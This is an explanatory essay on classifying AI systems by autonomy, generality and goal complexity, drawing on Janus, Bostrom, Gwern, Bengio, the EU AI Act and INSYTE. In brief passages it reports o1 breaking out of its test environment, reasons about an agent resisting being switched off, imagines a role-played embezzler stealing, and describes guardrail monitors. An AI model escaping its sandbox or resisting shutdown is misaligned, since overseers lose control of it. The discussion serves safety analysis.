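The result also depends on how the programmer uses the probabilities. A milder review reads "The acting was fine, but I checked my watch four times." After this review, the model gives "good" a probability of 0.06 and "bad" 0.05, so the program labels the review positive. But "good" may score higher only because people write "the film was good" more often than "the film was bad". To check, the programmer replaces the review with "I saw a film", and the model gives "good" 0.09 and "bad" 0.03. The review therefore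 multiplied the probability of "good" by 0.06 ÷ 0.09, or about 0.67, and that of "bad" by 0.05 ÷ 0.03, or about 1.67. A program that compares these ratios would label the review negative.

The programmer has changed the classifier's answer without changing the model. She could also turn the same model into a rough translator by prompting it with "The French for 'cheese' is". The review sorter does one task and fits G.1 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale, although the model inside it can do many others.

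### Where specialisation comes from

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a self-supervised model with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and tested it on reading comprehension, translation and summarising without training it for any of them. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after an article and let the model continue. Many of the results were poor. GPT-3, released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, did much better, especially when the prompt included a few solved examples. Adding examples to the prompt, called *few-shot prompting*, doesn't change the model's weights.

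Janus objects that such tests tend to underestimate a base model, because they measure how well it continues a list of correct answers. The model might do better with a different prompt, and testers can't try every prompt. Failing with one prompt therefore doesn't prove that the model can't do the task, and a low generality score may partly reflect the tester's failure to find a better prompt.

In 2021 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term *foundation model* for a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. They chose "foundation" partly because such a model is unfinished and usually serves as a base for products rather than as a product itself. They also warned that products built on the same model can all inherit its defects.

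*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference in training to separate two of its five types of system. A system is "black-box" if developers trained an opaque model directly for the task at hand, and "general-purpose" if they trained it for a general objective and then adapted it. The other three types are hand-coded systems, "glass-box" systems whose learned rules an expert can inspect, and agentic systems.

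Rystrøm and colleagues' example of a black-box system is a program for screening job applications, which Amazon trained on ten years of CVs and later scrapped because it was biased against women. Their general-purpose example is MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched to help business owners understand local rules. Its job was narrow too, but it ran on general models from outside suppliers, and a model's breadth is a poor guarantee that it will do any one task well. MyCity wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, which Rystrøm and colleagues blame on a lack of testing for that particular job.

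A prompt can specialise a foundation model, as in the cinema's review sorter, and so can *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. *DINOv2 Rocks Geological Image Analysis* (2024), for instance, adapts an image model trained mostly on pictures of everyday scenes and objects. Both methods start from what the model learned in its original training, so the choice of training data matters most.

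Protein models show this. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Meta's ESM-2, whose largest version has 15 billion parameters, learned by predicting hidden letters in many millions of these strings. Biologists can use it for several tasks, such as predicting a protein's shape or whether a mutation is likely to do damage. But it can't classify a film review, because its data contain nothing about films. Self-supervised text models are broad mainly because people write about almost everything.

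ESM-2 is also hard to place on either side of Rystrøm and colleagues' boundary. Its developers gave it a general training objective, and others adapt it to later tasks, so it seems to belong with the general-purpose systems, but a biologist would call it specialised. A classification that infers breadth from training method will misplace models like ESM-2, even though the two usually go together in language models.

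### Vision models trained without labels

The image classifier in earlier sections learned from pictures that people had labelled. Developers can now do most of the training for such a classifier without labels. *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025) reports that DINOv3, a self-supervised vision model, learned from 1.7 billion images. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the model achieved state-of-the-art results on a wide range of visual tasks without fine-tuning its encoder. Users can keep the encoder unchanged and train a small extra network for each task.

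A hospital could attach two small networks to the same self-supervised encoder, one for finding tumours and another for finding broken bones. It would still need some labelled X-rays, because unlabelled pictures don't reveal which shadows doctors call tumours. *DINOv3* presents self-supervised learning as a way to eliminate the dependence on manual annotation, which is a fair description of how the encoder learns but not of the tumour detector as a whole. The detector would be as specialised as before, even though most of its network could serve many other purposes.

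A vision encoder is harder to redirect than a language model. The cinema's programmer could set a new task by typing a sentence, but DINOv3's encoder outputs only numbers, so someone has to build and train a part that turns them into an answer. *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* does this for robotics, using DINOv3 as the vision component of programs that learn how a robot should move.

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video and about a million still images. Assran and colleagues then stopped changing the encoder's weights and trained a small network on top of it for each test. On one test of recognising movements, V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3%, while DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, scored 50.7%. On ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in still pictures, V-JEPA 2 scored 85.1% and DINOv2 86.1%. The two models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the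 effect of the method, but it fits the idea that a model's strengths depend on its training data.

Another test used videos of people cooking. Given a clip that stops one second before the next action, the system had to predict that action from 3,568 possibilities, such as "wash sink". The right action was among its five best guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged across actions. The previous best system, which had about eight times as many parameters, scored 27.6%.

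Even this training was not entirely neutral between tasks. One of the video collections, taken from YouTube, was so untidy that Assran and colleagues selected scenes from it to match a mixture of the training sets from four smaller collections. These included the cooking videos and the collection used to test recognition of movements. The selection raised average test scores by 1.4 percentage points in one comparison. They kept the test videos out of the pool, but the selection still let them steer the model towards certain tasks without labelling anything.

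### From predicting video to moving a robot arm

Learning to predict hidden parts of a video doesn't train a model to predict what would happen if a robot moved its arm. To add this ability, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder again and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video. The recordings included the arm's position in each frame, but no labels for the task or whether the robot succeeded. The predictor learned to estimate the representation of the next frame from the earlier frames and the arm's movements. The researchers call the resulting model V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

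To use it, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The system then looks for movements a that minimise

‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁,

where s is the arm's present position, z is the representation of what the camera sees now, and z_g is the representation of the goal picture. It tries out hundreds of random movements in the predictor, keeps those whose predicted results come closest to the goal, and samples new movements similar to them. After ten rounds it makes the best movement it has found, looks through the camera again and makes a new plan. The distance from the goal picture plays much the same part as the cost in the design by LeCun, who is one of the paper's authors.

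Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot videos. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. The table gives the average success rates over ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
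| Reach a position while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Reach a position while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

With 20 trials per task, each success is worth five percentage points, so the difference in carrying a box means little. But the difference in placing a cup, 16 successes against 3, is large, and Octo had learned from over a million recorded robot movements before a rival team tuned it on the same robot collection. V-JEPA 2-AC needed about 16 seconds to plan each movement. A system based on Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes and never picked up and placed either object.

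The researchers did some of the planning themselves. For pick-and-place tasks, they gave the system three pictures, showing the arm grasping the object, the object near its destination and the final position. The system switched from one picture to the next after a set number of steps. The researchers also manually tried several camera positions to find one that worked well. Within each stage, the system chose its own movements, which suggests GC.2 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of goal complexity. For GC.3, it would have to work out for itself that it must grasp the object before moving it. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that longer plans remain difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

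The V-JEPA 2 encoder has no goal of its own. It labels cooking videos when paired with a small network, and it controls a robot when combined with a different network, a search procedure and an image of the goal.

### Agent, oracle, genie or tool?

Before large language models, people who thought about powerful AI often classified it by the role it would play in human affairs. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished *oracles*, *genies*, *sovereigns* and *tools*. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, while a sovereign pursues broad, long-term aims without waiting for commands. A tool, like most software, does a job without pursuing aims of its own.

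*Janus' Simulators*, a commentary on the essay, illustrates a similar division with global warming. An oracle would answer a question about how best to stop it. A genie would write an angry letter to the coal industry when told to. An agent with the built-in goal of stopping it would work towards that goal without being told to.

Janus argues that a base model is none of these, although it can behave like any of them.

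| Category | Why a base model doesn't belong in it, according to Janus |
|---|---|
| Agent | Training didn't optimise it for any single goal, and it can write characters with opposite goals equally readily |
| Oracle | Training made its text realistic, and a realistic reply may be false or may not answer the question |
| Genie | Following instructions is only one of the many patterns in its training text |
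| Tool | Nobody optimised it for a particular job |

Unlike an oracle, a base model responds to a question by predicting what text is likely to follow it. Given "What is the capital of Australia?", it may continue with "Canberra", or with "What is the capital of Brazil?", because lists of quiz questions are common. If the text so far looks like a conversation between people who are bad at geography, "Sydney" might be the best prediction.

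Janus proposes calling such a model a *simulator* and the things it writes about *simulacra*, and compares the simulator to the laws of physics. Those laws govern both foxes and rocks, but they don't have a fox's goal of catching rabbits. Likewise, a model writing a crime story may produce a detective who plans an arrest and a thief who plans an escape. Each character behaves like an agent, and both disappear when the story moves on. Janus concludes that a predictive model could simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the model's limits.

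Self-supervised learning makes a model's autonomy harder to grade. In AlphaZero, the trained program is also the player that, loosely speaking, wants to win. When a base model writes a story about a thief, the thief's plan belongs to the character rather than the model. One could grade the complexity of the thief's goals, but that grade wouldn't describe the model, since a different prompt would make it write a weather report instead.

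### Is there an actor behind the role?

Janus is unconvinced that a base model is an agent whose only goal is to play roles or to predict text well. An agent that wanted to predict well would have reasons to write text that is easy to predict, to improve itself and to resist being switched off. Ordinary next-token training doesn't encourage any of this. The model predicts each token of existing text, and its predictions never become part of what it reads next, so training never rewards it for changing what happens later.

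Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed a related view in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They recommend describing a chatbot as playing a character, so that people can say the character "believes" or "wants" something without assuming that the model has beliefs and desires like a person's. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which a player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot may claim to have thought of an object, but if the user regenerates its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. It seems never to have settled on one. On this view, the model maintains a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation continues.

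*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* raises one objection to treating base models as harmless simulators, which is that a model's output can end up in the training data of later models. Suppose a model finds a very good way to explain a mathematical formula. People learn the explanation from a chatbot and repeat it in papers and blogs, which become training data for the next model. If that model can produce the same explanation, it will predict the new text better, so training strengthens the ability. The first model has then influenced the world in a way that lowers its successor's loss, without either model needing to intend it. Janus's argument about training holds for a single run on a fixed collection of text, but it is weaker when people use each model before the next one is trained.

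Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, objected in 2023 that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Somebody who multiplies 89 by 97 can easily write "8,633 = 89 × 97". A model that reads from left to right is given 8,633 first and has to find its factors to predict the rest reliably. A good enough predictor could therefore be more capable than the people it appears to imitate. Janus also rejects the idea that the best human examples limit what a model can do, so Yudkowsky's objection is mainly to treating the word "simulator" as reassuring.

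A role can also have real consequences. If a model playing an embezzler has access to a bank account and steals from it, the money is gone whether or not anyone behind the character wanted it. Janus accepts that a model can cause the same effects as a dangerous agent without caring about them. Role-based scales and efficacy depend on what the model is connected to and who is watching it, and very little on whether it is "really" an agent.

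Another weakness of Janus's account is that it assumes the network learned to do what its training rewarded. The training objective alone doesn't prove what the finished network learned, as the difference between a loss and a goal suggests. The essay gives good reasons not to assume that a base model has a goal, but only research on the model itself could show that it has none.

### What tuning and a scaffold add

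Few people use base models directly. Developers usually begin with *instruction tuning*, training the model on requests paired with good responses. The loss can be the same as before, but the data now consist mostly of text in which a helpful character does what somebody asks. The model now reliably answers the quiz question about Australia. In Bostrom's terms, it has moved towards being an oracle or a genie, and Janus cites InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this kind, as an example of genie-like behaviour.

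Reinforcement learning changes more. The model produces complete responses, and a person, another model or an automatic test scores them. In one common method, training increases the average value of

r(y) − β log [π(y) ÷ π₀(y)],

where r(y) is the score of response y, π(y) is the probability that the model now gives to y, and π₀(y) is the probability before this stage. The second term is a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, and β sets its strength. If a response scores 2, has become ten times as probable as before, and β is 0.1, its value is 2 − 0.1 × 2.3, or about 1.77.

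When a base model is trained further with reinforcement learning, its own output affects the rewards it receives. If the response is a long series of actions, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program, training can strengthen early actions because of what they lead to later. Janus's main reason for denying that a base model is an agent therefore doesn't apply to a model trained this way. Such a model could still resemble an actor playing a single character, but it might also have acquired something closer to a goal.

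Rystrøm and colleagues say that adding a scaffold moves a system from reacting to inputs towards repeated reasoning and action. They treat agentic systems as a subset of general-purpose ones, because developers usually build them by adding a scaffold to a general-purpose model. But they also list self-driving cars as agentic, and a car that can only drive is not general-purpose. Most recent agents were built from general-purpose models, but the definition of an agentic system should not require this.

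Suppose one company builds four products from a single base model. The grades below are based on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, applied by analogy with their published profiles.

| Product | What the company added | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text continuer | Nothing | A.1, or not applicable | GC.0 for the model, though its characters may plan | About G.3 |
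| Film-review sorter | A fixed prompt and a comparison of two probabilities | A.1, or not applicable | GC.0 | G.1 |
| Chat assistant | Instruction tuning and some reinforcement learning | A.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Office agent | Training on long tasks, and a scaffold | A.3 | GC.4 | G.3 or higher |

The text continuer and the review sorter have identical weights but differ in generality. The chat assistant and the office agent started from those weights but now have different ones, and they differ mainly in autonomy and goal complexity. All four can be called the same model because they share an origin, but a buyer can learn almost nothing from that about what they do.

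### Generality in the EU AI Act

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act, quoted in the Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different systems. The definition uses the word "including" to introduce models trained with "self-supervision at scale", so a model trained in another way could also qualify, and self-supervision alone isn't sufficient.

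Recital 98 gives self-supervision more weight. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *EU AI Act*, the recital treats models as general-purpose if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. Read literally, this would include ESM-2, which works only with proteins.

In July 2025 the European Commission published more specific advice, its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

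The Commission says this amount of computation is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 10⁹ parameters would then reach 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²³. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts looked at eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. Training them took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is in the lower part of that range.

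Computation is an odd measure of generality, because a developer could use any amount of it on one narrow task. The Commission had considered testing what models can do instead. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* reports that the EU's AI Office considered benchmarks "too immature" to provide reliable criteria. The draft also set the threshold at 10²² operations, a tenth of the final figure. The final test is more sensible because it also requires the model to generate language or pictures. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission regards language as a strong sign of generality because it is central to reasoning, knowledge and communication.

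The criterion is only indicative, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model produces text and may have used more than 10²³ operations, but it isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists image upscaling (making a picture sharper and larger), weather forecasting and gaming as other specialised uses that can exclude a large model. A smaller model can still qualify if it competently performs a wide range of tasks. V-JEPA 2's encoder generates neither language nor pictures, so it doesn't meet the indicative criterion, although it's debatable whether its many uses in video amount to significant generality.

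Fine-tuning rarely changes who is responsible for a model under these rules. A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the company would have to use more than 10²⁴. A cinema chain that tuned the model on its own reviews would use far less. Its review sorter would do one narrow job, but the original developer would keep the duties for the general-purpose model inside it.

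## Can one scale cover both autonomy and generality?

The European Commission's test for general-purpose models does not measure how much a model does without supervision. A single scale for both generality and autonomy would be simpler than separate scales. It would work if generality and autonomy nearly always rose together, because a system's grade for one would then indicate its grade for the other.

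A loose correlation between autonomy and generality would not be enough to justify a single scale. Tall people usually weigh more than short people, but a doctor who needs a patient's weight to calculate a dose still weighs the patient. A single scale misplaces any system that is high on one property and low on the other, and those may be the systems people most need to grade correctly.

### OpenAI's five stages

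In July 2024, Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI had a five-level scale for its progress towards AGI. They compare it to the driving levels and say that OpenAI's senior leaders regarded it as a work in progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the definitions from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced.

| Level | Name | What the AI can do | What the level mainly adds |
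|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Converse in ordinary language | |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve problems at a human level | Performance |
| 3 | Agents | Take actions | Autonomy |
| 4 | Innovators | Aid in invention | Performance on new problems |
| 5 | Organisations | Do the work of an organisation | Generality and autonomy |

Autonomy and generality both rise from the bottom to the top of OpenAI's scale. A chatbot answers one message at a time, while an organisation does many kinds of work without outside direction at each step. OpenAI has a reason to track both on one scale, because its goal, AGI, combines them. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, quotes the company's definition of AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

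A system can reach a high level without reaching the lower ones. A Waymo taxi takes actions all day but can't write an essay, and AlphaFold aids invention but can't hold a conversation. Many supermarkets run well without anyone on staff who could solve a hard physics problem, so software that could run one might reach level 5 without reaching level 2.

A system's level also depends on which wording of the scale one uses. Metz and Ghaffary describe level 3 as AI that can spend several days acting for a user, and level 4 as AI that can come up with innovations. These conditions are stricter than taking actions (level 3) and aiding invention (level 4). AlphaFold meets only the weaker condition for level 4, because people do the inventing.

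OpenAI's own products have followed the order more closely. The company released ChatGPT in 2022, its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and its web agent, Operator, in January 2025. These releases offer some support for the scale as a company's roadmap, but little evidence about AI systems that other people build for other purposes.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished *tool AI* from *agent AI* by their last step. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then displays the result, as Google Maps displays a route, and leaves people to act on it, while an agent carries out the action itself.

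Karnofsky thought advanced AI could stay in "tool mode" and would be much safer that way. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern disagrees in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will be more profitable and more intelligent.

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much one can speed up a process by improving part of it. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time and the software becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

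1 ÷ [h + (1 − h)/s].

As software gets faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose an insurer's software takes nine minutes to assess a claim and a clerk takes one minute to approve it, so the clerk's share of the time, h, is 0.1. Removing the clerk would save only a tenth of the time. If the software becomes nine times faster, the process takes two minutes instead of ten, and the clerk accounts for half of it. Removing her would then double the speed.

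People working with a program can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players compete using chess programs. Gwern recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders, but later mostly picked from the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure towards agents to continue.

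The argument about intelligence is that a system learns more from data it can choose. Suppose a laboratory uses software to find, to within 0.1 °C, the temperature between 0 and 100 °C at which a glue fails. Each test shows only whether the glue held. If the temperatures are random, the software needs on the order of a thousand tests. If it can choose them, it can test at 50 °C, then at 25 or 75 °C depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten tests are enough, because 100 ÷ 2¹⁰ is just under 0.1. Gwern cites the general result that, for a simple problem of this kind, choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error rate of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

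Gwern finds similar gains throughout machine learning when systems can make choices. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to compute, and a program can choose a network's design. By playing against itself, AlphaGo could explore positions that never appeared in the human games.

However, much of this isn't autonomy in the sense of working without supervision. A chat model that concentrates on certain words in a question is no more able to send an email than one that doesn't. The glue software could choose every temperature while a technician decided whether to run each test. Gwern replies that there is no sharp boundary between a program and its surroundings, and that a program does better the more of its surroundings it controls. A robot would run the tests faster than the technician, but the laboratory can still decide where the program's control ends, and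 it gets most of the saving without the robot by running ten tests instead of a thousand.

*Tools want to become agents* makes a shorter argument about planning. A charity might ask a tool AI for the best fundraising plan that its resources allow. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it run the campaign. The charity can instead require a plan for its staff to carry out, but that plan may be worse.

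These arguments give good reasons to expect more autonomy, but they don't link it to generality. High-frequency trading is one of Gwern's main examples, and trading programs are highly specialised. If competition turns narrow tools into narrow agents, a single scale would misplace the resulting systems.

Autonomy in an open-ended job depends on generality, because the job tends to present many obstacles that require different abilities. A travel assistant that can book trains but can't read a cancellation notice in Italian, for example, has to stop and ask for help. An agent needs far fewer abilities to trade shares or drive a taxi alone.

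### Three ways to keep them apart

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a large collection of AI *services* could do every kind of work without any single system being general. Each service does a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some help to develop new services, so the collection keeps growing. A publisher might use separate services to translate a novel, check the translation and lay out the pages. An editor would still decide what to publish, and no service would run the publishing house.

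One objection is that dividing the work has drawbacks. The layout service isn't told that the translator moved a pun to the next page, whereas one agent doing the whole job would have that information. Drexler answers that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions, because those decisions are seldom urgent. This is a good answer to the argument from Amdahl's law when decisions can wait. An editor who takes a week to choose a novel hardly delays a book that takes a year to publish, but a share trader who took a week would be too slow to be useful. Drexler does not deny that people will build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying of concerns about agents that "their importance is assumed, not debated".

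In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a very general system with almost no autonomy. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that suggests explanations for what people have observed and another that answers questions with probabilities. A biologist could ask how likely a compound is to lower blood pressure, and the system might answer 0.3 without having any goal concerning what she did next.

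Bengio and colleagues also want to use such a system as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a simple program would block the action if the estimate was above a set limit.

However, anyone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent. A programmer could repeatedly ask it which action would be most likely to make a company richer, and connect the answers to software that carries them out. This is Karnofsky's last step again. Bengio and colleagues can fairly reply that the autonomy would then come from the added software, which people could restrict separately, and that the model wouldn't be working towards a hidden goal of its own. That reply defends the distinction between autonomy and generality, but doesn't show that people would keep them apart. The paper also proposes a research programme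 rather than reporting on a finished system, so it can't show how well a Scientist AI would compete with agents.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, classifies AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. By intelligence he means competence at tasks, which other schemes call performance. AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence. A driverless taxi is strong in intelligence and autonomy, and a good chat model is strong in intelligence and generality. Aguirre is most concerned about systems strong in all three, because they could replace people instead of helping them. He would regulate a system more strictly the more of these properties it combined.

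Critics can object that a rule covering only systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence may apply too late, since a company with an intelligent, general chat model needs only a scaffold and some extra training to add autonomy. Aguirre's proposals partly meet this objection because they would also cap the computation companies use to train and run models, regardless of autonomy. A single scale would make the problem harder to notice by placing the chat model some way below an agent without showing that the model lacks only autonomy.

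### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

Driverless taxis and chat assistants, both in wide use in 2025 and 2026, show that a more autonomous system can be less general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile four systems, which form six pairs. In three pairs, the more autonomous system is the less general one. In one pair it is the more general one, and in the other two the systems tie on one of the properties. Because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose four very different systems, these counts don't show how often the more autonomous of two systems is less general.

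Autonomy and generality go together much more among software agents. Most of the products that Staufer and colleagues studied run on the same few general models, even products for quite narrow jobs. This also counts against Drexler's picture of many separately built services, which he drew before one language model could do so many jobs. Companies instead give a shared model the roles he described for separate services.

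Some improvements increase both autonomy and generality. For example, the preserved reasoning that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also helps an agent work alone for longer.

Tools can also increase autonomy in ways that nobody planned. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions a test in which o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a fault in the test. This suggests that a capable model's autonomy depends on how well people have secured its environment, as well as on what they meant to allow. The testers had given o1 the task and the tools, however, so this is hardly a case of a tool becoming an agent by itself.

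Even among general models, breadth doesn't determine autonomy. ChatGPT Agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale varies with how people use it, while the model's breadth stays the same. The dependence therefore seems to be mainly one-way, because a system needs broad abilities to do a wide range of work alone but can have them and still need supervision. One scale for both is reasonable for tracking a single company's language models but misleading for AI systems in general.

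### A switch, a ladder or a matrix

Mökander and colleagues reviewed schemes that organisations use to decide which systems their AI ethics rules should cover, and compared the three basic forms of classification they found.

A *switch* sorts systems into two groups. The definition of AI systems that the IEEE published in 2020 is a switch, based mainly on whether a system has some autonomy and can adapt to its context. A *ladder* ranks systems. In 2018 Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed five levels of potential harm, with no special measures at the bottom and a partial or complete ban at the top. A *matrix* describes each system on several dimensions. The OECD uses four: context, data, model, and task and output.

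| Form | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | People without expert knowledge can remember and apply it | It draws one line across a continuous range, so it covers too much or too little |
| Ladder | It can match stricter rules to higher levels | Somebody has to judge the level, often with little evidence |
| Matrix | It can show which precautions a particular system needs | It takes a lot of work, and new technology can make its categories obsolete |

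Mökander and colleagues judge these forms by whether they suit their purpose, are simple and clear, and stay stable over time. They rate the ladder highly for stability, but their ladders rank harm, which doesn't depend on a particular technology. OpenAI's stages also form a ladder but lack this advantage, because names like "chatbots" refer to kinds of product that may change or disappear.

Ladders also give people a reason to cheat, because a manager who wants to finish a project may prefer a low grade that avoids extra scrutiny. A matrix creates the same temptation, but the manager has to justify several grades instead of one.

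A switch is a ladder with two rungs, and a ladder is a matrix with one dimension. One can therefore turn a matrix into a ladder by discarding information, but can't recover the matrix from the ladder. For example, six grades of autonomy and six of generality make 36 combinations. A six-rung ladder on which both rise together describes only six of them exactly. Any rung chosen for one of the other 30 misstates its autonomy, its generality or both.

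Organisations can combine a yes-or-no test with a ranked scale. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act used a yes-or-no test to decide what counts as an AI system, then levels of risk to decide which rules apply.

### INSYTE's eight dimensions

*INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) presents a matrix for classifying systems from rule-based programs to language-model agents. It argues that level-based scales group characteristics arbitrarily. Carmakers use labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" for cars that don't fit the official driving levels. ALFUS, an American scheme from 2005, had already graded robots separately for mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from people.

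INSYTE grades a system from 0 to 5 on each of eight dimensions.

| Dimension | Level 0 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | People have written rules for everything it does | People have mostly given it only high-level objectives |
| Adaptiveness | Works only in controlled conditions | Prepares for many kinds of change, handles unforeseen ones and improves |
| Breadth | Does one kind of task | Does many kinds, with variations |
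| Depth | Each task takes one routine step | Each task takes many very complex steps |
| Environmental diversity | Nothing else is present | No limit on what it may meet or how those things interact |
| Environmental dynamism | Little or no change | Change is large, fast or frequent in at least two of these respects |
| Independence from intervention | Can't work without continuous help | Never needs help in its intended uses |
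| Independence from oversight | People watch it continuously | People check only after something has gone wrong |

Breadth is close to what other schemes call generality. The last two dimensions cover autonomy, in the sense of working without supervision. They are separate because a system may need no help and still have to be watched. For example, a driverless train might run well by itself while the law requires an attendant to monitor it. Porter and colleagues criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for combining these two dimensions in one grade.

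Underspecification measures how little of a system's behaviour its engineers specified, rather than how little its operator controls. A system scores higher if it learned its behaviour from examples than if a programmer wrote the rules, and higher still if most of the examples were unlabelled. Self-supervised learning therefore raises a system's score on this dimension without necessarily making the system broader or more independent, so the dimension suits specialised models such as ESM-2.

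A radar chart shows the result as a shape with eight corners, and the University of York's *INSYTE* web page has a free tool for drawing one. Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried the scheme, seven before a revision and nine after. Fifteen thought it could be useful in their work. Some found it hard to choose between neighbouring levels, particularly for breadth and depth. The evaluation measured how easy and useful people found INSYTE. It did not test whether two people working separately would give the same system the same grades, which would matter more to anyone comparing products that different companies had graded.

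### Two hospital systems on the same rung

Suppose a hospital uses two automatic systems. A cart carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards at night, following a strip on the floor and stopping when its camera detects an obstacle. A language-model agent reads patients' emails, moves their appointments, and arranges interpreters and transport. Both act without staff approval. Staff check both systems' logs every week and can switch either one off.

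On Feng and colleagues' scale both would be at level 5, because the user only observes. INSYTE separates them. The grades here are approximate.

| Dimension | Medicine cart | Appointments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | 1: mostly fixed rules, with a trained obstacle detector | 5: a general model with a broad objective |
| Adaptiveness | 1: stops and waits | 3: works out some of its own responses to cancellations |
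| Breadth | 1: one task, with different destinations | 3: a few kinds of task, with many variations |
| Depth | 1: a few routine steps | 3: many steps, some of them complex |
| Environmental diversity | 2: few kinds of object, few interactions | 4: patients, doctors, clinics and their rules |
| Environmental dynamism | 1: quiet corridors | 4: very frequent changes |
| Independence from intervention | 4 | 4 |
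| Independence from oversight | 4 | 4 |

The agent's grade for underspecification could be 4 or 5. Porter and colleagues suggest choosing the higher level in such cases to avoid underestimating the risk.

The two systems need different precautions. Engineers can test the cart by putting typical obstacles in its path, because it can do only a few things, but they can't test the agent on every email a patient might write. A clerk who checked the agent's log each week wouldn't learn much either, because they would have to work out why it moved forty appointments to find the one it shouldn't have moved. The hospital might let the agent change routine appointments on its own but require a nurse's approval whenever an email mentions new symptoms. This would lower the agent's independence from intervention where a mistake matters most.

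### Can eight grades still guide a decision?

Eight dimensions with six levels each allow 6⁸, or 1,679,616, combinations, which is too many to write a policy for each. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that technical classifications can split systems so finely that it becomes unclear which differences matter. For their own five types, they keep a distinction only if it affects a public value such as transparency or non-discrimination. INSYTE is meant mainly for safety engineering, but a similar test can make it manageable.

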